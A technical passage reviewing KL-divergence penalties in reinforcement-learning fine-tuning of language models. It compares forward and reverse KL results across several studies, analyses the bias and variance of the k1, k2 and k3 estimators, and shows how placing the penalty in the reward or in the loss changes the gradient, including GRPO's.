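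The headline comparison changes much more than the direction of the KL. The reverse KL run penalised every prompt and kept the reward on all of them. The forward KL run penalised only prompts that the model had nearly mastered, using only correct responses, so the penalty never opposed learning on a hard problem. The threshold also matters. When Li et al. used the whole dataset for both the reward and the penalty with Jensen–Shannon, Pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6, above the starting model, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO.

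### Moving gradually from one direction to the other

A family called α-divergences fills the space between the two KLs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, number it so that α → 0 gives forward KL and α → 1 gives reverse KL. Their target p is the filtered model, which Dymetman, one of the paper's authors, had helped to define in earlier work, so this is distribution matching with no separate reward term. Training samples from the policy and gives each response the gradient coefficient

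(p(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1,

minus a baseline, the average over the other responses to the same prompt.

For the three-answer example, the filtered model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose that the policy has drifted to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Subtracting the exact average as the baseline gives these coefficients:

| | A (wrong) | B (right, too common) | C (right, too rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
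| α = 0 | −1.00 | −0.12 | +4.00 |
| α = 0.5 | −0.91 | +0.03 | +1.33 |
| α = 0.99 | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.12 |

At α = 0, the update lowers B and strongly raises C, which restores the original mix. At α = 0.99, it treats B and C almost the same, and the method becomes nearly identical to training on the reward alone.

Kruszewski and colleagues also prove why accuracy takes over. If a is the policy's share of correct answers, the divergence is

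(1 − a^α) / (α(1 − α)) + a^α × (the divergence between the mix of correct answers and p).

As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit unless a is 1, so the mix of correct answers becomes a tie-breaker. In one example, the target is split evenly between two correct answers. One policy also splits evenly between them but is wrong 34% of the time. Another gives them 80% and 10% and is wrong 10% of the time. As α approaches 0, the balanced policy is closer to the target (0.42 against 0.57), but at α = 0.99 it is much further from it (34.1 against 10.3).

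Computing p requires the starting model's probability of answering correctly, which the training code estimates from just four responses per problem. Using 128 responses showed no clear advantage. The weights caused more trouble, making training unstable for α of about 0.5 or less until Kruszewski and colleagues capped the coefficient at 10. Their "forward KL" run therefore limits the pull toward answers that the policy has nearly stopped producing.

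The experiments tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The last column below gives the entropy of the model's lemma choices, a measure of how varied they were.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
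| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 2.74 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Accuracy rises with α over almost the whole range, while coverage and variety fall. The test set has only 200 problems, so each problem is worth half a point of Pass@256, and the forward KL run solves just three more problems than the starting model by that measure. The large differences are in Pass@1 and variety.

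The third row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because on this task an ordinary reverse KL penalty with a high β had nearly the same effect as switching to forward KL. The high-β run was one point less accurate than the forward KL run, solved two fewer problems and had slightly more variety.

Li et al. ran the same family inside their own set-up, which provides the control that their headline comparison lacks. These runs used the near-perfect prompts, stored responses and β of the forward KL run, and only the divergence changed. (The paper numbers α the other way round. The values here follow Kruszewski and colleagues.)

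| | BIRD Pass@16 | Spider Pass@16 | Maths Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, every prompt | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.8, near-perfect prompts | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5, near-perfect prompts | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.2, near-perfect prompts | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL, near-perfect prompts | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Spider, the gain comes from the direction of the penalty. The run closest to reverse KL scores the same as applying reverse KL to every prompt, and scores rise steadily towards the forward end. On maths, about 9 of the 12.5 points gained are already present at α = 0.8, near the reverse end, so most of the apparent reduction in forgetting probably comes from rehearsing solved problems and leaving the hard ones unpenalised. A run that applied reverse KL only to the near-perfect prompts would settle this, but Li et al. don't report one.

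### A forward KL that was steadier but scored lower

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, reached the opposite conclusion about direction, but for a different penalty. Their objective has two reverse KL terms, one towards the starting model and one towards the most recent policy, π_t. The second term serves the same purpose as PPO's clipping, and together the two amount to one reverse KL towards a blend of the two models. When Qwen2-7B was trained with PPO to give helpful answers, this objective raised its average AI-judge score from 9.07 to 9.52.

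He and colleagues tested the direction by switching the KL term towards π_t to forward KL while keeping the term towards the starting model reverse. Over three random seeds, the forward version learned more smoothly but ended with a lower reward. They attribute this to mode-covering, which they think made the policy too conservative to find high-reward answers.

That explanation is doubtful, because the two KLs are nearly identical when two models are close, and here the policy makes only about four updates before π_t catches up with it. A visible gap between the curves more likely comes from how the forward term was computed. The paper deducts (π_t/π_θ) log(π_t/π_θ) from the reward for each token. The average of this deduction over the policy's tokens is the correct forward KL, but PPO code normally treats the reward as a constant, which makes the gradient wrong. For example, if π_t is (0.5,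 0.5) and the policy is (0.9, 0.1) over tokens A and B, the deduction is −0.33 for A and 8.05 for B, which averages to the correct 0.511. But the large deduction for B makes the policy choose B even less often. The correct gradient on the log odds of A is −0.4β, whereas this one is about +0.75β, which moves the policy further from π_t. The reverse term doesn't have this problem, because the part of its gradient lost by treating the reward as a constant averages to zero.

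A penalty that pushes in the wrong direction is unlikely to make learning smoother, so the code may have differentiated the term, or the term may have been too small to matter. In either case, the result is weak evidence against forward KL in general and no evidence about a forward KL towards the starting model.

Other comparisons that use a recent policy instead of the original reference favour forward KL. *DyJR* (2026), which keeps the policy close to its recent versions, reports an average maths accuracy of 32.5% with forward KL and 29.4% with reverse KL. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) builds a heuristic target from the current policy, and forward KL to that target clearly beat reverse KL. The paper's explanation is that the policy should follow a rough target only loosely, and that forward KL penalises it for discarding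 tokens that are likely under the target but leaves it freer to explore others.

The starting model still mattered as a reference in He and colleagues' final method, which replaces PPO with weighted supervised fine-tuning. Removing the pull towards that model produced needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never reached an end marker.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. In the Lean experiments, GRPO without a penalty is near the top at Pass@1 and joint last at Pass@256, so a study that reports only one number can favour either side. He et al. scored single answers, as did *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which found reverse KL better on mathematics. Li et al. emphasise many attempts and unfamiliar tasks, where forward KL does best. Their forward KL runs were no less accurate than reverse KL on single answers, but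 they applied no penalty to the exploration prompts, where it could have lowered that accuracy.

Variety is harder to measure than accuracy. Li et al. trained a model to answer SQL questions in five styles and found that reverse KL left it using mostly one style, while forward KL preserved more. They identified each response's style by its opening, but responses can open differently and still use the same reasoning. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested methods designed to keep maths answers diverse and found that the number of distinct approaches still fell. For one method, 80.6% of the gain in textual variety came from rewording the same approach.

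The effect of the penalty also depends on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses where training converges under a KL penalty. It concludes that the penalty preserves useful diversity in a capable starting model, with some loss of training accuracy, but limits how much a weak one improves. The Lean results may therefore not carry over to weaker models, since the starting model in those experiments already solved 86.5% of the test problems within 256 attempts.

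Differences in penalty strength may be the largest confounder in these comparisons. Li et al. chose β = 0.01 for reverse KL because runs with values above 0.02 learned less than DAPO did, and they used the same β for forward KL on a different set of prompts. Their Jensen–Shannon runs used 0.2. Close to the reference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only a quarter the size of either KL, so a coefficient of 0.2 is about as strong as 0.05 on a KL, five times the forward KL setting. Raising the Jensen–Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.2 improved Pass@16 on BIRD by 4.3 points, while switching from reverse to forward KL changed it by 0.2 points. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would apply the same penalty to the same prompts in both directions, vary β for each, and compare the whole curves of accuracy against coverage.

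## Choosing an estimator: measuring KL from sampled tokens

For either direction of KL, the training code must estimate the divergence from text sampled from the policy. The usual estimators, k1, k2 and k3, all estimate reverse KL, but they differ in how far a single estimate tends to fall from the true value. This section compares them as measurements of KL, such as a logged number or a deduction from the reward, because differentiating an accurate estimate doesn't always give the correct gradient.

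### Why code samples instead of summing

The exact sequence-level KL has too many terms to sum directly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that efficient algorithms for computing it exist for some very simple language models, but are not to be expected for neural networks.

The exact token-level KL is easier, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and code could add up the terms. But the sum takes a lot of memory, because it needs the full list of probabilities from both models at every position. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts modern vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and two bytes per number, one model's lists for a 4,000-token response take up 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for the probabilities of the sampled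 tokens alone.

Most training code therefore keeps only the log-probability of each sampled token under each model. Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) assumes this setting and names the estimators k1, k2 and k3.

### Deriving the three formulas

**k1** comes straight from the definition. Reverse KL is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's samples, and with δ = π_ref/π_θ each sample contributes

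k1 = −log δ.

The expected value of k1 equals the KL, but single values are often negative even though the KL never is. When the two models are close, the expected value is small and positive, while single values are often much larger positive or negative numbers.

**k2** relies on the fact that δ averages 1 over the policy's samples, since Σ π_θ × (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1. A Taylor expansion turns this into an estimate:

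1. Write δ as exp(log δ) and expand it: δ = 1 + log δ + ½(log δ)² + ⅙(log δ)³ + …
2. Average both sides over the policy's samples. The left side is 1, so 0 = E[log δ] + ½E[(log δ)²] + ⅙E[(log δ)³] + …
3. Move E[log δ] across. Reverse KL is −E[log δ], so it equals ½E[(log δ)²] + ⅙E[(log δ)³] + …

Keeping only the first term gives

k2 = ½(log δ)².

k2 is never negative, and its error consists of the cubic and later terms, which are tiny when δ is near 1. Schulman reaches the same conclusion by treating the average of k2 as an f-divergence with f(x) = ½(log x)², which has the same curvature at x = 1 as the KL's −log x. This f is convex only up to x = e, so the average of k2 isn't an f-divergence in general, but the argument needs only the curvature near 1.

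**k3** adds a control variate to k1. A control variate is a quantity with a known average that tends to move in the opposite direction to the estimate, so that adding it cancels some of the noise. Here the quantity is δ − 1, which averages zero. When the policy samples a token that the reference rates as more likely, k1 is negative and δ − 1 is positive. For any number λ, the estimate −log δ + λ(δ − 1) has the right average. The best λ depends on both full distributions, so Schulman sets it to 1, which gives

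k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

Since log δ is never more than δ − 1, k3 is never negative. The expansion in step 1 shows that k3 equals k2 plus the terms k2 leaves out.

The same trick works for forward KL. Its plain estimate from the policy's samples is δ log δ, and subtracting δ − 1 makes every value non-negative. For the policy at (0.9, 0.1) and the reference at (0.5, 0.5), the correction changes the estimate from −0.33 to 0.12 for A and from 8.05 to 4.05 for B. The average stays the same, and the standard deviation falls by more than half.

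### Bias and variance on two tokens

An estimator's bias is the gap between its average and the true value. Its variance measures how widely individual estimates spread around that average, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Averaging n samples divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged.

For the same two-token policy, the estimates of reverse KL are:

| | A (sampled 90% of the time) | B (sampled 10% of the time) | Average | Variance |
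|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.435 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.113 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.455 |

The true value is 0.368. k2's estimates vary least but are 23% too low on average, regardless of sample size. Its mean squared error is smaller than k1's with up to 46 samples and larger with more. When Tang and Munos averaged 100 simulations on a small table of probabilities, k2 also had a lower error than k1 with few samples, then levelled off at a higher error.

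k3 does slightly worse than k1 here, so its reputation must come from somewhere else. The next table keeps the reference at (0.5, 0.5) and moves the policy.

| Policy's probability of A | True KL | Standard deviation of k1 | of k2 | of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0998 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.388 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0.337 | 0.674 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.457 | 0.738 | 4.47 |

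At 0.55, k3's standard deviation is about 150 times smaller than k1's. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and two with k3. k2 is as good as k3 there, with a bias of 0.25%. But at 0.99, k3 is about ten times noisier than k1.

Amini and colleagues prove a result that explains the switch. The covariance between k1 and δ − 1 is minus the sum of the two KLs, from which it follows that

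variance of k3 − variance of k1 = χ²(π_ref ‖ π_θ) − 2 × (reverse KL + forward KL).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (δ − 1)² over the policy's samples. When the models are close, each KL is about half of χ², so the right-hand side is about −χ². k1's variance is also about χ², so k3 removes nearly all of it. As the models move further apart, χ² grows much faster than the KLs. At 0.9, χ² is 1.778 and twice the sum of the KLs is 1.758, so k3's variance is slightly higher than k1's.

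Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with equal widths. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. With a true KL of 0.5, the figures were 2, 1.73 and 1.7, and k2 was 25% too high. He concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator". But by the variance formula for equal-width normal distributions, k3 has lower variance than k1 only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats, as it was in both tests. At 2 nats, k3's standard deviation is 3.5 times k1's.

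So k3 is the better estimator when the KL per sample is small, up to a few tenths of a nat in these examples. The KL per token is usually that small while the policy is still close to its reference.

k2 has an advantage for spotting unusual tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how far a policy has moved since it wrote a batch of responses, so that training can discard responses with large local changes. The paper computes the exact token-level KL where the full distributions are available. Otherwise it recommends k3 for the average over a response and k2 for finding the largest value, because k2 gives 2.65 for both a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall in probability, while k3 gives 6.70 for the rise and 1.40 for the fall.

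### Rare samples with very large ratios

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, dispute the description "strictly better" because the chi-squared term can be very large, or even infinite, when the reverse KL is modest.

In the two-token policy at 0.99, A has a k3 of 0.188 and B has a k3 of 45.1. A batch of 20 tokens has an 82% chance of containing no B, in which case every estimate is 0.188, against a true value of 0.637. Because the estimates are identical, you can't tell from their spread that the average is less than a third of the true value. k1 would give 0.683 on the same batch.

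For normal distributions, Liu and colleagues show that k3's variance is finite only if the sampling distribution's variance is more than half the reference's. They then broke the condition on purpose, with a reference of standard deviation 1 and a sampling distribution of standard deviation 0.2. The true KL was 1.134, and each run used 10,000 samples:

| | Average of k1 | Average of k3 | Standard deviation of k3 |
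|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.127 | 0.814 | 8.8 |
| Run 2 | 1.134 | 0.682 | 4.1 |
| Run 3 | 1.135 | 0.660 | 1.5 |
| Run 4 | 1.126 | 0.977 | 26.7 |

k1 was within 1% every time, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. k3 was too low every time. The run with the smallest scatter was the furthest from the truth, because it was the one that contained the fewest extreme samples. In theory k3 is still unbiased here. In practice, almost all the samples fell in an interval that holds little more than half of the reference's probability, so δ averaged between 0.52 and 0.85 instead of 1. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this kind of mismatch, since it concentrates a policy on fewer responses than the reference spreads over.

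The problem is far worse when code applies k3 to a whole response. k1 gives the same value either way, because the tokens' log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response. But k3 also uses the ratio itself, and ratios multiply across tokens. In the earlier example of a response with twenty independent A-or-B choices at (0.9, 0.1), the true KL is 7.36 nats. Summing k3 token by token gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 3.0, about the same as k1's 2.9. Applying k3 once to the ratio for the whole response gives a standard deviation of about 27,000.

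Amini and colleagues tested this with GPT-2. Their reference model was fine-tuned on film reviews, and their policy was the same model after further training to write positive ones. They sampled 4,000 policy responses to each of 512 prompts. The k1 estimate of the KL was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one response per prompt. The k3 estimate, computed on whole responses, was 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Choosing λ from 1,000 samples, instead of fixing it at 1, made the estimator as good as k1, but no better.

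The large values came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the trained one almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing δ. Missing some of these rare reviews in the sample would also lower the average. A response with a log ratio of 6.76 has a δ of about 0.001, so its k3 is about k1 − 1. Unless the sample includes a rare response with a δ large enough to raise the average, the estimate is up to one nat too low.

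Whole-response k3 also requires exponentiating the log ratio, which overflows in 32-bit floating point once log δ passes about 88. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) lists the exponential among k3's pitfalls and uses k2 instead. The paper works with whole-sequence ratios because its models fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. When samples come from the current policy, overflow is practically impossible, because δ averages 1 and therefore exceeds e⁸⁸ with probability at most e⁻⁸⁸. This bound is not guaranteed for samples from other distributions.

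### Tokens that the sampler never draws

k3 has the right average only if δ − 1 averages zero, which requires the policy to be able to sample everything that the reference can. Liu and colleagues give a clean counterexample. Let the policy be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference uniform from 0 to 2. The reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693. Every sample has δ = 0.5, so k3 is always 0.193. It is too low by exactly 0.5, the share of the reference's probability that the policy can't reach, and more samples won't help.

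A language model gives every token some probability, so sampling from its full distribution satisfies the condition. But generation software often truncates the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Both drop the rest and rescale what remains. If the training code then scores the tokens with the model's full probabilities, those probabilities no longer match the distribution the tokens were sampled from. According to the documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, the result is then still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL.

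The direction of the error depends on the estimator. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the sampler uses top-p with p = 0.95. The sampler never draws the third token and draws the other two with probabilities 0.9375 and 0.0625.

| Reference | True KL | Average of k1 | Average of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.0114 | 0.0010 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.305 | 0.138 |

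Truncation therefore biases both estimators. When the policy is close to the reference, it biases k1 more, making the estimate more than five times too high. Without truncation, k1 is accurate there only because its positive and negative values nearly cancel, and removing the unlikely tokens removes some of the negative values. Each value of k3 is already small, so k3 loses only the missing token's own contribution, about half of the total in this example.

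Truncation always causes this bias, which is absent when the sampler uses p = 1 and no top-k limit. The size of the bias in real training runs is an open question, since it depends on how much probability the policy and the reference place on the discarded tokens. Rescaling the policy's probabilities to match the sampler doesn't fully repair k3. In the lower row of the table, k3 would still underestimate the truncated policy's KL by 0.2, the reference's probability for the missing token.

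Even without truncation, sampled tokens can come from a different distribution than the one being trained. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes practical training as inherently off-policy, because the software that generates responses does its arithmetic slightly differently from the software that trains the model, and because the policy changes while it is still learning from the same batch.

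### Exact KL at each step of a sampled response

Amini and colleagues propose a better use of the information that the models already compute. Their estimator is an application of Rao–Blackwellisation, a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known. It works as follows:

1. Sample a response from the policy.
2. At each position, take the text so far as given and compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, summing over the vocabulary.
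3. Add up the results over the response.

k1 is noisy because both the text so far and the next token are sampled. This estimator removes the noise from sampling the next token. It is unbiased and never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than k1's. In the earlier example of three A-or-B choices, it gives the exact KL of 1.10 nats for every response, because the earlier choices don't affect the later ones. For the response A, A, B, k1 gives −0.43.

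With real text, the earlier tokens matter and some noise remains. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. In the one-response case, k1 would need about twice as many responses to be as precise. This gain is useful but far smaller than k3's 150-fold improvement on two nearly identical tokens. A different method, which weights each distinct response by its chance of appearing in the sample, did not significantly reduce the standard deviation.

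Amini and colleagues also used the idea in training, with a matching estimate of the gradient. Over five runs with each method, results with k1 varied widely, while the new estimator gave high rewards and moderate KL every time. They then trained 18 models with each method at β between 0.01 and 0.1. The new estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. This was one task on a small, old model, so the size of the effect may differ for other tasks and models.

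According to the paper, the method adds no computational overhead. This is fair for running time, since the model already computes the full next-token distribution in order to sample, but it leaves out memory. Sampling needs each distribution only briefly, whereas computing the KL requires both models' distributions for the same position at the same time. Code that runs the two models at different times therefore has to store at least one model's distributions.

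### Exact KL for the likeliest tokens only

Zhang and Ba reduce that storage with what they call top-k KL. The name refers to which terms the code computes exactly, not to top-k sampling. For reverse KL, at each position:

1. Take the k tokens that the policy rates most likely, and add up their exact terms, π_θ log(π_θ/π_ref).
2. Draw one extra token from the remaining tokens, in proportion to their probabilities under the policy.
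3. Multiply that token's k1 by the total probability of the remaining tokens, and add the result.

This estimator is k1 when k = 0 and the exact KL when k equals the vocabulary size. For any k in between, its average equals the exact KL. Zhang and Ba prove that its variance is never higher than k1's when both draw from the same distribution. The forward version works the same way, but uses the reference's most likely tokens and draws the tail token from the reference.

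With the policy at (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), the reference at (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and k = 1, the first token's exact contribution is 0.365. The other two tokens have a combined probability of 0.1, so the tail term is −0.120 if the extra token is the second and −0.161 if it is the third. The estimate is 0.245 or 0.204, and its mean is the true KL, 0.228. Its standard deviation is 0.02, compared with 0.54 for k1.

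Drawing the extra token separately makes the estimate more precise. If the code reused the token the policy wrote, the tail term would jump between zero and a large value, because that token falls outside the top k only occasionally. A separate draw also avoids the truncation problem at each position. Zhang and Ba take both the top-k set and the tail distribution from the policy before any top-p cut, so the sampler's settings affect only the preceding text.

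The top-k KL experiments used k = 32, which means storing a few dozen numbers per position instead of more than 100,000. In a synthetic test with a vocabulary of 32,000, top-k KL had lower gradient error than sampling alone at every setting, but the test did not measure error in the KL value. In a training experiment, a three-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine, using a KL penalty against a slowly moving reference. Averaged over seven test sets, it scored 34.8% with k3, 36.4% with top-k reverse KL and 42.3% with top-k forward KL. The forward run also used half the learning rate of the others, so the estimator may not account for the whole gap.

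Leaving out the tail barely affected the forward run, which scored 42.2%, but it can matter much more when measuring KL. In the three-token example, the first term alone is 60% higher than the true KL because it includes the token that the policy has made more likely and leaves out the tokens that it has made less likely. The error shrinks as k grows and the remaining tokens hold less probability, but taking more samples does not remove it.

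## Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator that measures KL correctly can still push the policy the wrong way during training. For a two-token policy at (0.9, 0.1) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), adding k3 to the loss pushes the policy back towards the reference about twice as hard as reverse KL would, but subtracting k3 from the reward pushes it further away.

The results below hold for a single choice, such as one next token, sampled from the current policy. They become more complicated when the choice affects later tokens or when the samples come from an older policy.

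### Two parts of one gradient

The average of an estimate k over the policy's samples is the sum over y of π_θ(y) k(y). The parameters θ appear in that sum twice. They set the probabilities π_θ(y), which determine how often each y turns up, and they also appear inside k, because its formula contains π_θ(y). Differentiating takes three steps:

1. The product rule gives one term for each appearance: Σ π_θ(y) ∇k(y) + Σ k(y) ∇π_θ(y).
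2. As in the policy gradient, ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y).
3. The gradient of the average is therefore E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π_θ].

Tang and Munos call E[∇k] the path-wise derivative and E[k ∇log π_θ] the score function derivative. The first measures how each sample's estimate changes when the samples are held fixed, and the second measures how the mix of samples changes when the estimates are held fixed.

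Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every arithmetic operation in the training code, but it can't differentiate through drawing a token, because the result is a token's number in the vocabulary, which has no derivative. So when the code averages k over a batch and adds it to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only E[∇k]. When the code subtracts k from the reward, it first marks k as a constant (a stop-gradient), and the policy gradient then supplies only E[k ∇log π_θ]. Each placement omits one of the two terms in the gradient of E[k].

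For the two-token policy, let z again be the log odds of A. The true gradient of reverse KL with respect to z is 0.09 × log 9, or 0.198. Because it is positive, a training step that reduces the penalty lowers z and moves the policy back towards the reference. With k3, putting the penalty in the loss gives a gradient of 0.400, and putting it in the reward gives −0.202. These add up to the true gradient, 0.198. Shah and colleagues note that, in general, adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient up to a constant factor.

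### The six combinations

Both placements can be written in the same form using gradient coefficients. The coefficient is k itself when the penalty is in the reward, and Liu and colleagues differentiate k with respect to log π_θ to get the coefficient when it is in the loss. These derivatives are easy to compute because log δ = log π_ref − log π_θ, so log δ falls by one whenever log π_θ rises by one.

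| Combination | Coefficient | For A | For B | Average gradient on z | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | −log δ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 | reverse KL |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| k2 in reward | ½(log δ)² | 0.173 | 1.295 | −0.101 | average of k2, minus reverse KL |
| k2 in loss | −log δ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 | reverse KL |
| k3 in reward | δ − 1 − log δ | 0.143 | 2.391 | −0.202 | reverse KL minus forward KL |
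| k3 in loss | 1 − δ | 0.444 | −4.000 | 0.400 | forward KL |

The formulas come from the papers, but the numbers come from applying each coefficient to this one policy. Each average weights A's coefficient by 0.9 × 0.1 and B's by 0.1 × (−0.9), so it equals 0.09 × (A's coefficient − B's coefficient).

**k1.** Differentiating reverse KL gives a coefficient of −log δ + 1. The 1 is the same for every sample, so it drops out by the zero-mean identity, leaving −log δ, which is k1. Putting k1 in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues and InstructGPT do, is therefore correct.

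k1 in the loss keeps only that 1. The reference has no θ in it, so it disappears on differentiation, and the penalty becomes the same as subtracting β from every reward after the baseline has already been taken off. Its average effect is zero, though single samples still push z up by 0.9β or down by 0.1β. The formula is an unbiased measurement of KL and yet no penalty at all, which is why Liu and colleagues use it as their main counterexample to choosing estimators by how well they measure.

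**k2** underestimates the reverse KL for this policy (0.285 against a true 0.368), but in the loss it gives the exact reverse KL gradient, since the derivative of ½u² is u. This works only because automatic differentiation ignores the policy's effect on which samples are drawn. With that effect included, the gradient of k2's average is 0.198 − 0.101 = 0.097, so adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which works for k1 and k3, would roughly halve the penalty here.

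Liu and colleagues present the equal gradients of k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as a new result, but Tang and Munos had already derived the gradient of k2 and noted that a stop-gradient on the log ratio gives the same gradient. The two penalties have the same coefficient for every sample, so their gradients have the same mean and variance. They can still behave differently in training, because PPO code usually deducts k1 before it subtracts the baseline and normalises. Normalisation then rescales the k1 penalty along with the reward but doesn't affect a k2 loss.

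In the loss, k3 acts as a forward KL penalty. Its gradient is (1 − δ) ∇log π_θ, and the ∇log π_θ term averages to zero under the policy. The remaining term, −E[δ ∇log π_θ], is the forward KL gradient, estimated by reweighting the policy's samples.

The pull toward the reference comes entirely from the control variate in k3, δ − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. The k1 part contributes nothing to it. Tang and Munos show this by restoring the multiplier λ, so that the estimate is −log δ + λ(δ − 1). The estimate is an unbiased measurement of reverse KL for every λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of forward KL. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and with λ = 2 the penalty doubles. With λ = −1 the estimate still averages 0.368 for the two-token policy, but training on it drives the policy away from the reference.

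When k3 is in the reward, its coefficient is k1 + δ − 1. The k1 term gives the reverse KL gradient and the δ − 1 term gives the negative of the forward KL gradient, so the total is 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202.

Measurements of the gradient agree with the algebra. Tang and Munos used a choice among 100 options, for which they could compute the exact gradient. As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct estimate kept shrinking, while the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off at much higher values. Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, but not k2, on a small model that writes strings of 0s and 1s, where the chance of a 1 depends on how many 1s came before. Over 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only k1 in the reward had a low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest.

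### Why k2 and k3 go wrong in the reward

Deducting a penalty from the reward lowers the probability of the tokens with the largest penalties. To keep the policy near its reference, the penalty should therefore be large for tokens the policy now overuses and small, or even negative, for tokens it underuses. k1 does this because it can be positive or negative. It deducts 0.588 for A and adds 1.609 for B, so B becomes more likely again.

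k2 and k3 are never negative. They record how far the ratio δ is from 1 but not on which side. B's probability has fallen to a fifth of its reference value, a bigger proportional change than A's rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so both formulas deduct far more for B. The policy then chooses B even less often, which raises B's deduction further. The property that makes k3 pleasant to read on a training chart is what ruins it as a deduction.

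Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because it shifts all the deductions equally. Keeping the policy close to the reference makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it. When the policy has moved only to (0.55, 0.45), the true gradient is 0.0497, but k3 in the reward gives −0.0003, so there is practically no penalty.

Putting k3 in the reward sometimes gives the right sign. If the reference is (0.1, 0.9) and the policy has moved to (0.2, 0.8), the token with the biggest proportional change is the one that became more common. k3 in the reward then gives 0.030, which has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the true 0.130. But reinforcement learning more often concentrates a policy on tokens that were already likely, and then the sign is wrong. When Shah and colleagues trained language models with k3 in the reward, the runs collapsed.

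### The KL term in GRPO

GRPO is the best-known method with k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues write its loss, for fresh samples, as

−average[R̃(y) log π_θ(y)] + β · average[δ(y) − 1 − log δ(y)]

where R̃ is the reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. According to Liu and colleagues, the reason that *DeepSeekMath* gave for choosing k3 was Schulman's description of it as an unbiased estimator. That is a property of the value, and it implies nothing about the derivative.

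Putting the penalty in the loss has the small side effect of making its strength relative to the reward vary with the prompt. If four of a group's eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so normalising doubles the reward gap between right and wrong responses. If only one is correct, the gap triples. The KL term stays the same size, so it is about a third weaker relative to the reward on the harder prompt.

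The more important effect is on individual tokens. The coefficients for reverse KL and for GRPO's term are nearly equal when δ is close to 1, but they diverge as δ moves away from 1 in either direction.

| Policy's probability compared with the reference's | δ | Reverse KL, −log δ | GRPO, 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
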